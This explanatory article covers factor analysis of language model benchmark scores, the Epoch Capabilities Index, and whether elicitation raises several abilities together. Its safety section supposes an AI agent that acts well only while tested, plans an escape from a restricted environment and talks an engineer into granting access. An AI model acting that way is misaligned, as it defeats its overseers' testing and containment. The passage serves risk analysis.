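# The general capability factor in language model benchmarks, and whether elicitation raises several abilities at once

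## Benchmarks, correlated scores and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a language model's score is the share it answers correctly. Developers publish scores for many benchmarks, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other fields, and a model that leads on one usually leads on most of the others. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of benchmark results, opens with a typical case. When Google released Gemini 3, Google's table showed the model ahead on nineteen benchmarks.

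Rank correlation across models measures this. It compares how two benchmarks, such as one in mathematics and one in programming, rank the models that have scores on both. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they have no consistent relation, and −1 means one reverses the other. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of about fifteen. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category. Some of these pairs have only a handful of models in common, and models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so the figures probably overstate how well a mathematics score predicts a coding score among models released around the same time.

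Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for a pattern in which every pair of tests in a set correlates positively. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found this pattern among eight language model benchmarks. The correlations for the 28 pairs ranged from 0.42 to 0.96, though each was calculated from only a few models.

Analysts can summarize a pattern like this with a latent variable, a quantity that they can't observe directly but infer from things they can observe. A physician, for example, infers the severity of an infection from temperature, pulse and blood counts. For language models, the candidate is a general factor, a single latent variable that contributes positively to every benchmark in a set and accounts for much of what the scores have in common. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted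 for 75% of the variance (the spread in scores) among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

All of these figures compare different models. A separate question is whether better elicitation of a single model raises its abilities together or only some of them.

### Drawing out an ability and teaching a new one

Language model training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. For example, pretraining raises the probability of "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Post-training is all the training that follows. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Post-training on questions paired with good answers makes it answer instead.

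Scaffolding is software around the model that does not change its parameters. A programming scaffold might run the code the model wrote, return the error messages and let the model try again. Scaffolds can complicate comparisons between models. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on placing many benchmarks on a common scale, results collected from outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for every model.

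Elicitation means raising the performance that people get from a pretrained model through post-training, prompting, tools or more inference compute (computation spent while the model works on an answer). One easy form is asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The blog post *AI Safety* (2026) repeats a finding of the second International AI Safety Report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from such techniques, applied after the initial training.

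Post-training can also add something new to a model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses "elicit" more narrowly, for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) that brings out structure already in the model, and "teach" for fine-tuning that adds structure the model lacked. Test scores do not distinguish the two, because a model that already had a skill and a model that lacked it can both fail a task before fine-tuning and pass it afterwards.

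Their proposed measure counts how much information the model takes in. The trainer presents *n* labelled examples in sequence and records, before each update, how improbable the model found the correct label. The sum of these losses is the cost of the labels at first sight. The trainer then subtracts what *n* fresh examples would still cost the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \; - \; n \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

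Here ℓ is the loss on example *i* under the model's parameters before training on that example, and *L*<sub>test</sub>(θ\*) is the final model's average loss on new data. The remainder, the excess description length, estimates how much reusable structure training added to the parameters. The total is small relative to the improvement if the model already had the ability, and the average per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. If the ability was absent, the total is large and the average per example may rise at first.

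A single example can therefore elicit a great deal. Suppose a model has eight skills that might fit a task, all equally likely, and one yes-or-no label rules out seven of them. The label then supplies three bits of information about the task, although a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit on average. Identifying which skill to use takes far less data than acquiring the skill.

Whether training on a task elicits an ability or teaches it also depends on what the model learned before. Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment from a companion paper in which first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication turned a later task from a teaching case into an elicitation case and cut the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Their framework so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the training data contain the correct answers, and not reinforcement learning,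 which is a large part of current post-training.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a case where elicitation fails. The researchers paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. Their method, which uses no human labels, did no better than random guessing with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model could presumably spot the word "sun", but it had no reason to connect the word with quality unless someone supplied that connection.

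A developer can produce joint gains by choosing what to train a model on. Post-training on proofs, program code and negotiation transcripts may raise scores in mathematics, programming and persuasion at once by teaching each skill separately.

### Spearman's general factor

The idea of a general factor comes from the study of schoolchildren. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, in which he compared pupils' standing in school subjects with their performance on simple sensory tests, such as judging which of two tones was higher. At an English preparatory school he obtained these correlations:

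| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and Spearman gave even more weight to their order. Classics has the highest correlation with each of the other activities, French mostly comes next, and the values shrink in nearly the same order along every row and column. We would expect this pattern if every activity depended on one common source, classics heavily and music much less. Most surprisingly, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with telling two tones apart (0.40), so a special faculty of hearing could not be the main link between music and the other activities.

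Closely related subjects did share something extra. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated that what his two Latin tests had in common overlapped by about 74% with what his two French tests had in common, leaving 26% particular to each language. This remainder is a specific factor, meaning something that one test or group of tests measures beyond the general factor.

In a group of 36 village children, he also found that those with a finer sense of pitch appeared less intelligent, until he corrected for age and the correlation changed sign. The sample was too noisy to establish much else. The same problem arises with language models, where release date is an obvious candidate for the confounding variable.

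Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". This wording leaves open whether there is one function or several, and he excluded the nature of the function from the paper's scope. Elsewhere, according to Science News' *Essence of g*, he regarded the factor as more than a statistic and linked it to "mental energy".

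Krakauer calls these two positions psychometric *g* and psychological *g*. Psychometric *g* is a regularity in the scores that anyone can check by computing the correlations. Psychological *g* is a single capacity inside the person that causes the regularity. A researcher can accept the regularity and reject the capacity, as several schools of psychology have done since Spearman's time. Similarly, a price index summarizes how thousands of prices move, often very well, but doesn't cause them to move.

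### Two claims about general capability

The same separation applies to language models, and it leaves two claims to test:

- (a) Scores correlate between models, strongly enough that one general factor summarizes much of the difference among them.
- (b) When someone changes one model so as to get more out of it, several distinct abilities of that model rise together. A short name for this is co-elicitation.

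The correlations above support (a) but provide little evidence about (b). Epoch AI explains why with two hypothetical worlds. In the first, a single ability governs performance on every task, so any improvement spreads to all of them. In the second, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because their customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but co-elicitation would be routine in the first and would happen in the second only where a developer had worked on several abilities at once.

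How analysts prepare the data adds to the difficulty. Before its component analysis, Epoch AI merged each model's results across reasoning settings and kept the highest score on each benchmark. This is sensible for comparing models, but it removes the comparison that (b) needs, between the same model with less and more elicitation.

Psychologists face the same gap between how people differ from each other and how one person changes over time. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an example in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively between people. When researchers followed individuals over time, however, one subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

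For cognitive abilities, the most direct evidence comes from Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They had 101 young adults perform nine tasks of memory and perceptual speed on about 100 days each, then compared correlations between people with correlations across each person's days. The general factor was much weaker within persons. On an index that reaches 3 when all nine tasks contribute equally to the leading dimension, the between-person data scored 2.93 and the within-person data 2.08. Removing long-term trends, such as practice effects, lowered the within-person score to 1.06. With those trends removed, the between-person correlations predicted a person's daily ups and downs no better than that person's own average did for almost all of the tasks.

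One reason is that much of what differs between people, such as their genes, stays the same in each person from day to day. Similarly, parameter count and pretraining text differ between language models but stay fixed when an engineer rewrites a prompt or adds a tool. If those two things produce most of the correlation between scores across models, a change that doesn't affect them need not produce the same correlation.

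The human result is limited evidence about language models, because day-to-day variation in a person's performance is a poor analogue of deliberate engineering. Practice is a closer analogue, and the data that still contained practice effects did look more like a general factor. But the participants practised all nine tasks, so their scores could have risen together without any shared ability, just as a broad post-training curriculum could raise a model's scores on everything in it. Claim (b) may still be true of language models, but establishing it requires measuring the same model before and after a change, including on abilities the change did not target.

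### Why joint arrival matters for safety

Whether elicitation raises several abilities at once matters most for planning, persuasion and self-modeling. Planning means working out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and persuasion means changing what people believe or choose. Self-modeling is a model's ability to accurately represent its own identity, situation, knowledge and likely behavior.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its servers. The agent must first pass a set of safety tests, and then runs in a restricted environment where an engineer must approve any request for wider access. An agent that can recognize tests, plan and persuade could behave well in the tests, find a route out of the restricted environment that depends on one approval, and talk the engineer into giving it. An agent that planned well but argued badly might not get the approval, and one with the opposite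 strengths might have no use for it. Either one would probably give itself away before deployment if it couldn't tell a test from real work. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, lists among the report's findings that some models can already do this and alter their behavior accordingly.

Suppose, for illustration, that an upgrade has a one-in-ten chance of lifting each of the three abilities past the level that the company's safeguards can handle. The chance that it lifts all three past that level is one in a thousand if the abilities improve independently, but one in ten if they always cross it together. In the second case, a company that had tested its safeguards against each ability separately and assumed independence would underestimate the chance by a factor of a hundred.

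Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent capability may take very little data and compute to bring out, which puts it within reach of people with limited resources. A customer's fine-tuning run or a better scaffold might therefore raise several of a model's abilities even after its developer has tested and cleared it.

A mathematics benchmark costs little to run, while a good measurement of persuasion needs human subjects. If the two abilities reliably rose together, a jump in the mathematics score would be a reason to repeat the persuasion study at once. But persuasion could improve while the mathematics score stays flat if the two rise separately, and only a direct test would detect the improvement.

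## How a general factor is computed from benchmark scores

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The columns often use different units. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a leaderboard of twelve benchmarks. Most report the share of correct answers, but GDPval rates professional work by comparing models' outputs head to head, which gives a rating with no fixed maximum, as in chess.

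Analysts first standardize each benchmark's scores. They subtract the benchmark's average across models from each score, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically are from that average. A standardized score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above average, whether the benchmark reports percentages or ratings. Each benchmark's scores now have a variance of 1, so a benchmark doesn't gain influence just because its scores spread over a wide range.

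Next comes a correlation for every pair of columns. The analyst multiplies each model's two standardized scores and averages the products over all models.

Suppose there are four benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.7. The correlation matrix is then

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 1 & 0.7 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.7 & 1 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The analyst now looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the variance. The variance of the best sum is the first eigenvalue of the matrix. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any weighted sum uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on.

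The four benchmarks are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 0.5. The variance of the weighted sum is 0.25 times the total of all sixteen entries in the matrix, or 0.25 × 12.4 = 3.1. The four columns have a total variance of 4, so the weighted sum accounts for 77.5% of it. The other three eigenvalues are 0.3 each. If the benchmarks were unrelated, all four eigenvalues would be 1 and the first would still account for 25%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks.

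This procedure is called principal component analysis, and the weighted sum is the first principal component. A benchmark's loading is the correlation between its scores and that component, here 0.5 × √3.1 = 0.88.

### The factor model

A principal component is only a summary of the scores. Factor analysis goes further and proposes a model of how the scores arise:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + s_{ij}$$

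Here *z*<sub>ij</sub> is the standardized score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, *g*<sub>i</sub> is the model's position on the general factor, and λ<sub>j</sub> is the benchmark's loading. The last term, *s*<sub>ij</sub>, is everything else that affects the score. By assumption, *g* has a variance of 1, and *s* is unrelated to *g* and to the *s* of any other benchmark. Two benchmarks can then correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. When every correlation is 0.7, each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84. The product rule also explains the order in Spearman's school data.

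If a benchmark's loading is λ, the general factor accounts for λ² of the variance in its scores, and everything else accounts for 1 − λ². For a benchmark with a loading of 0.6, the factor therefore accounts for 36% of the variance, not 60%, and the other 64% comes from elsewhere. We would expect a model two standard deviations above average on *g* to score 1.2 standard deviations above average on that benchmark, with a typical error of 0.8 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in fifteen such models would still score below average.

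Only part of the 64% is random variation between runs. The rest can come from a skill that only this benchmark tests or from training aimed at its question format. A single table of scores can't separate these sources, but running the same model several times would measure the random variation.

If fine-tuning raises a model's score on benchmark *j*, the gain could have come through *g* or *s*. Finding out which requires scores on the other benchmarks.

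Analysts commonly place each model on the factor by taking a weighted sum of its standardized scores, with weights *R*<sup>−1</sup>λ. A benchmark gets more weight if its loading is high and less if it largely repeats the others. In the four-benchmark example, every weight is 0.27. The table below shows these weights applied to an invented model.

| Benchmark | Score | Average | Standard deviation | Standardized score | Predicted from *g* | Residual |
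|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70% | 40% | 20 points | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Programming | 55% | 35% | 20 points | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Science | 60% | 55% | 10 points | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Long documents | 65% | 50% | 15 points | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The standardized scores add up to 4.0, so the estimate of *g* is 4.0 × 0.27 = 1.08. Multiplying this by the loading of 0.84 gives a predicted score of 0.9 on every benchmark, and the residual is the actual score minus this prediction. This model is better at mathematics and worse at science than predicted from its general level. Even if the analyst knows the loadings exactly, the estimate of *g* has a standard error of about 0.31, because four benchmarks are a small sample of what a model can do.

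### Total variance and common variance

Published percentages for "the first factor" can mean at least three things. The first principal component is chosen to explain as much of the total variance as possible, so it includes some variance specific to individual benchmarks. A common factor covers only the variance that benchmarks share, and analysts may report it as a percentage of the total variance or of the common variance alone.

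| Data | First component, share of total variance | First common factor, share of total variance | First common factor, share of common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks, all correlations 0.7 | 77.5% | 70% | 100% |
| Four benchmarks, all correlations 0.3 | 47.5% | 30% | 100% |
| Zhu's twelve benchmarks | 79.4% | 65% | 74.5% |

The last column reaches 100% in both invented cases because a single factor explains everything the benchmarks share, even if they share little. Zhu avoided this trivial result by extracting three factors before computing the share. The squared loadings on the three factors summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, and 7.79 is 74.5% of those sums combined. Dividing 7.79 by the twelve units of total variance gives the 65%. The same dataset therefore yields 65%, 74.5% or 79.4%, depending on the calculation, and extracting a different number of factors would change the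 74.5% again. Readers can't compare two studies' percentages without knowing which quantity each study reports.

### Choosing the number of factors

A table with twelve columns has twelve eigenvalues, most of which reflect little but chance. The simplest cutoff is the Kaiser rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. One standardized benchmark has a variance of 1, so the rule drops any factor that accounts for less variance than a single benchmark. Another approach is the scree plot, in which the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order and keeps the factors before the line flattens out, though people can disagree about where that happens.

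Parallel analysis corrects a flaw in the Kaiser rule. Even in random data, some columns correlate by chance and push the first few eigenvalues above 1. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of rows and columns, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding random eigenvalues. In Zhu's data, with 96 rows and twelve columns, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 against a random threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91 against 1.57, so only one factor was kept. Parallel analysis would also have rejected a second eigenvalue of 1.3, which the Kaiser rule would have kept.

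Parallel analysis can find too few factors when the first factor is very strong. Twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, so after a first value of 9.53 only 2.47 remains for the other eleven. To pass the threshold of 1.57, the second factor would have needed 64% of that remainder. A real but modest second ability could easily fall short. Statistical criteria that reward fit retain more factors, and one of them, the Bayesian information criterion, selected four on the same data. Zhu also found that three factors predicted withheld benchmarks slightly better than one overall average did, though only with linear methods.

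### Rotation and the arrangement of factors

Once an analyst keeps two or more factors, the loadings are no longer unique. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.80, two programming benchmarks also correlate at 0.80, and each mathematics benchmark correlates with each programming benchmark at 0.48. In one solution, all four benchmarks load 0.8 on the first factor, while on the second the mathematics benchmarks load 0.4 and the programming benchmarks load −0.4. These factors look like general ability and a leaning toward one subject.

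Rotation turns the axes without changing the correlations that the factors reproduce. Turning these two by 45 degrees gives one factor on which mathematics loads 0.85 and programming 0.28, and another with the loadings swapped. Two separate skills seem to have replaced the general factor, yet both solutions fit the data equally well. This rotation was orthogonal, which means it kept the factors uncorrelated. An oblique rotation allows them to correlate, and then each benchmark loads 0.89 on its own skill and zero on the other, while the two skills correlate at 0.6. The general factor from the first solution now appears as this correlation between the skills.

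Zhu chose an oblique rotation because an orthogonal one forces the factors to be uncorrelated and spreads the variance that benchmarks share across them. The lack of a general factor in a rotated table is therefore not evidence against one. Distinct skills may still exist even when every benchmark loads highly on the first unrotated factor.

Researchers can also use confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify an arrangement of factors in advance and test how well it fits the data. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements using the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. In the equations below, *y* is a model's response to a question, *f*<sub>k</sub> is a factor for benchmark *k*, and ε and δ are what remains unexplained.

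| Structure | Equation | Misfit (RMSEA) | Accuracy on held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | *y* = λ*g* + ε | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Correlated factors | *y* = λ*f*<sub>k</sub> + ε, with the *f*<sub>k</sub> free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Second-order | *y* = λ*f*<sub>k</sub> + ε, where *f*<sub>k</sub> = γ<sub>k</sub>*g* + δ<sub>k</sub> | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Bifactor | *y* = λ<sup>(g)</sup>*g* + λ<sup>(f)</sup>*f*<sub>k</sub> + ε | 0.05 | 0.95 |

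RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the observed correlations, so lower is better. AUC measures how well the structure separates right answers from wrong ones among those the researchers set aside, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the second-order structure, the general factor affects a question only through the factor for its benchmark, so the ratio of general to specific influence must be the same for every question in that benchmark. The bifactor structure removes this restriction by connecting each question directly to both the general factor and one specific factor. One mathematics question could then depend mostly on general ability and another mostly on mathematical training.

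The choice changes how large the general factor appears. In the example with mathematics and programming, if both subjects depend equally on general ability, the bifactor structure gives every benchmark a loading of 0.69 on the general factor and 0.57 on its specific factor. The general factor then accounts for 48% of each benchmark's variance, compared with 64% for the first unrotated factor. The unrotated factor is larger because it includes part of the variance that the two mathematics benchmarks share only with each other.

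The last three structures have nearly the same fit statistics, but correlated factors do much worse on the held-out answers. Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible structures can fit chance patterns. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, some structures still fitted well. A good fit alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has the particular abilities named in the diagram.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

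Standard factor analysis works best when most models have scores on most benchmarks. Over several years this is rarely the case, since old benchmarks saturate (nearly every new model scores close to the maximum) and people stop running them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this with item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In the ECI, entire benchmarks take the place of exam questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

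$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C*<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model *m* (its ECI value), *D*<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The score levels off near zero when capability is far below difficulty, and near 100% when it is far above.

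Epoch AI's example uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI the exponent is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%, and on WeirdML it is 0.37, which gives 59%. At an ECI of 140 the order reverses, with 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of ECI on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI separates models more sharply but within a narrower range.

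A benchmark's slope differs from its loading because the slope depends partly on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A shallow slope therefore doesn't have to mean a weak connection to general capability. Epoch AI estimates the noise in each benchmark separately.

The formula does not fix the scale by itself. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, sets the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful. The two anchor models have no margin of error because their values are fixed by definition, but other models do. For example, Epoch AI puts o1-mini at 136.6,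 with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

Putting benchmarks on a common scale requires models that were tested on more than one. In an earlier Epoch AI table of three mathematics benchmarks, Mistral 7B scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but has no score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME but has no GSM8K score. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME must be much harder. The fitting procedure can use that difference in difficulty to compare Mistral 7B with GPT-5. In practice, it adjusts all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones.

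The 2025 paper fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors. About four fifths of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a Bayesian method that yields a range of plausible values for each model.

The ECI assumes a single dimension of capability without testing for one, though its predictions provide a partial check. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they explained on average 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But Epoch AI acknowledges that a model with one outstanding specialty can get a low ECI. The S-curve is also partly a choice, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well. The idea that ten points mean the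 same improvement anywhere on the scale therefore rests more on assumption than on evidence.

### Missing scores

Zhu's leaderboard data covers 548 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to qualify, but only 96 had scores on all twelve. Zhu used these 96 for the main analysis to avoid estimating missing scores, so the results apply only to frontier models that had been tested on the newer, more expensive benchmarks.

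The alternative is imputation, which fills the gaps with estimates. Simple methods of imputation each bias the general factor in a predictable direction. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.7 and half the scores on the second are missing at random. Filling the gaps with the second benchmark's average lowers the correlation to about 0.49. Filling them with predictions from the first benchmark raises it to about 0.81, because the predicted scores follow the first benchmark perfectly, and this makes the general factor look stronger than it is. More careful methods avoid this by adding random variation to the predictions.

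The ECI uses only the available scores, and the missing ones are not random. Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models, so smaller models have more gaps, and developers may choose to publish the scores that make their models look good. Epoch AI tries to limit this selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

### Saturated benchmarks

Near 0% or 100%, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in estimated capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 55% takes about 1 point of ECI, while going from 90% to 95% takes about 3.6. A few mislabeled questions therefore affect the estimate far more near the top of the scale than in the middle. GPT-4o mini's scores of 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME both lie toward the flat ends of the curve, so they are weak evidence of how the two benchmarks compare in difficulty.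 A reliable comparison needs many models that have taken both. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Most models score near zero on new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its method therefore overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones.

Saturation also distorts correlations. An easy benchmark separates weak models and a hard one separates strong models, so the two may correlate poorly even if they test the same skill. Factor analysis can then produce separate "easy" and "hard" factors that don't reflect different abilities. Transforming the scores helps, but the result can depend heavily on the transformation. When Zhu replaced raw scores with ranks, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 94.5%, while stretching out the ends of the percentage scale gave 91.8%.

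### Few models and repeated models

With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.92. With a hundred models, the range narrows to about 0.58 to 0.79. Loadings are estimated from these correlations, so they are uncertain too. In one of Zhu's three-factor solutions, with 96 configurations, a benchmark had an estimated loading of 0.50, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.78.

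These calculations assume that the models are independent, but many on public leaderboards aren't. Hardy and colleagues point out that a large number of entries are variants of a few base models. The variants include fine-tunes, merges (which combine the parameters of several models) and quantizations (which store the parameters at lower precision). Counting each variant as a new model is pseudo-replication, which makes estimates look more precise than they are and pulls the factors toward whatever distinguishes the most popular model families. If a hundred entries consist of ten variants of each of ten base models, and scores within a family correlate at 0.9, the entries carry roughly as much information as eleven independent models.

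Hardy and colleagues handled this in part of their analysis by estimating a separate effect for each group of contributors. Zhu repeated the calculation with one row per base model, which cut the sample from 96 to 89 and raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. A jump that large with only seven fewer rows suggests that the share is unstable, and Zhu reports that the data only weakly determine the first factor's direction. The first principal component's share of total variance, 79.4%, is probably safer to quote from this dataset.

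Comparing variants of the same model is useful for studying elicitation. In Epoch AI's earlier table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. Its score rises from 36% to 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and from 5% to 10% on the much harder FrontierMath. These very unequal gains may reflect a similar rise in ability, because the model scores near the floor on FrontierMath, where even a sizable improvement adds only a few points.

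## How many factors the published analyses find

Published factor analyses of language models report between one and eight factors. The counts differ partly because the studies used different models and benchmarks, and partly because they used different rules to decide how many factors to keep.

### Three factors in early models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) uses scores from HELM, a public suite of language model tests. It covers 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 period, on 27 of HELM's 34 tasks. Seventeen of the models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56.

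The Hull method, which identifies the point where another factor no longer improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity, suggested three factors. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance. One covered comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage or summarizing an article. Another covered reasoning, including mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles. The third covered language modeling in the narrow sense of how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text.

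Burnell and colleagues concluded that language model capabilities are not monolithic, but their data support this only weakly. Their three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on the comparative fit index, which measures improvement over a model in which all tests are unrelated. Analysts usually want at least 0.95. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and again found three factors.

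The sample also contains some extreme cases, which a different method can't fix. On the reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average, while the next-highest model scored 1.0. Based on calculations from the published factor scores, those two models account for about 78% of the total squared deviation on the reasoning factor, and a single small InstructGPT model accounts for 56% of the total on the language modeling factor. Without these three models, the factors might be quite different.

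### One strong factor in a larger sample

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) drew on far more models. An early version, by Ilić alone, reported one factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. For the revised version, Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, where developers share models. They removed near-copies by comparing scores, then names and parameter counts, which left 591 models. Less strict filtering, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

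The mean correlation between the twelve tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human test batteries. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor: fluid reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Fitting that structure gave negative variances, which are impossible, so they dropped it and explored the data without a fixed plan.

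Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. The model chosen instead was a bifactor structure with a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance and had a mean loading of 0.81. The highest loading, 0.96, was for a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics.

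The twelve tests overlap in what they measure. Nine come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and the three knowledge scores correlate at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac also removed questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of the same test, which makes each test more consistent and probably raises the correlations between tests. They acknowledge that the general factor may be inflated because the battery was narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed.

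### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they aren't sure it counts as intelligence. They define intelligence by performance on novel tasks, and language models have trained on large amounts of text about the subjects of the tests. A high score may therefore reflect achievement, as it would for a student who has studied the material thoroughly but might still struggle with an unfamiliar problem.

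Ilić and Gignac cite a 2011 argument by the psychologist Douglas Detterman, made after IBM's Watson system beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM had built Watson to answer *Jeopardy!* questions, so the win was little evidence of how it would handle anything else. Detterman proposed giving such systems new intelligence tests that their designers had not prepared them for. Ilić and Gignac think that modern models may partly meet this standard, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But they also point to evidence that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases, and they leave the question open.

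Factor analysis can't show whether the correlations between benchmarks come from a general ability to solve new problems or from broad training in every subject, because both would produce much the same pattern. Tests with new material are more informative.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* provides some. The scores behind its single factor came from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes model evaluations, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on that factor. The researchers took this as a sign that the benchmarks largely repeat each other, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people:

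- Raven's matrices, in which the model completes a grid of patterns
- a spatial working memory test, in which it searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes it already knows are empty
- the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which it infers an unstated sorting rule from feedback and must notice when the rule changes

A program generated the text version of the matrices, so models could not have memorized the answers, though practice on similar puzzles might still help. Across ten models, the combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks. This suggests that the general factor extends to at least some unfamiliar material, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97.

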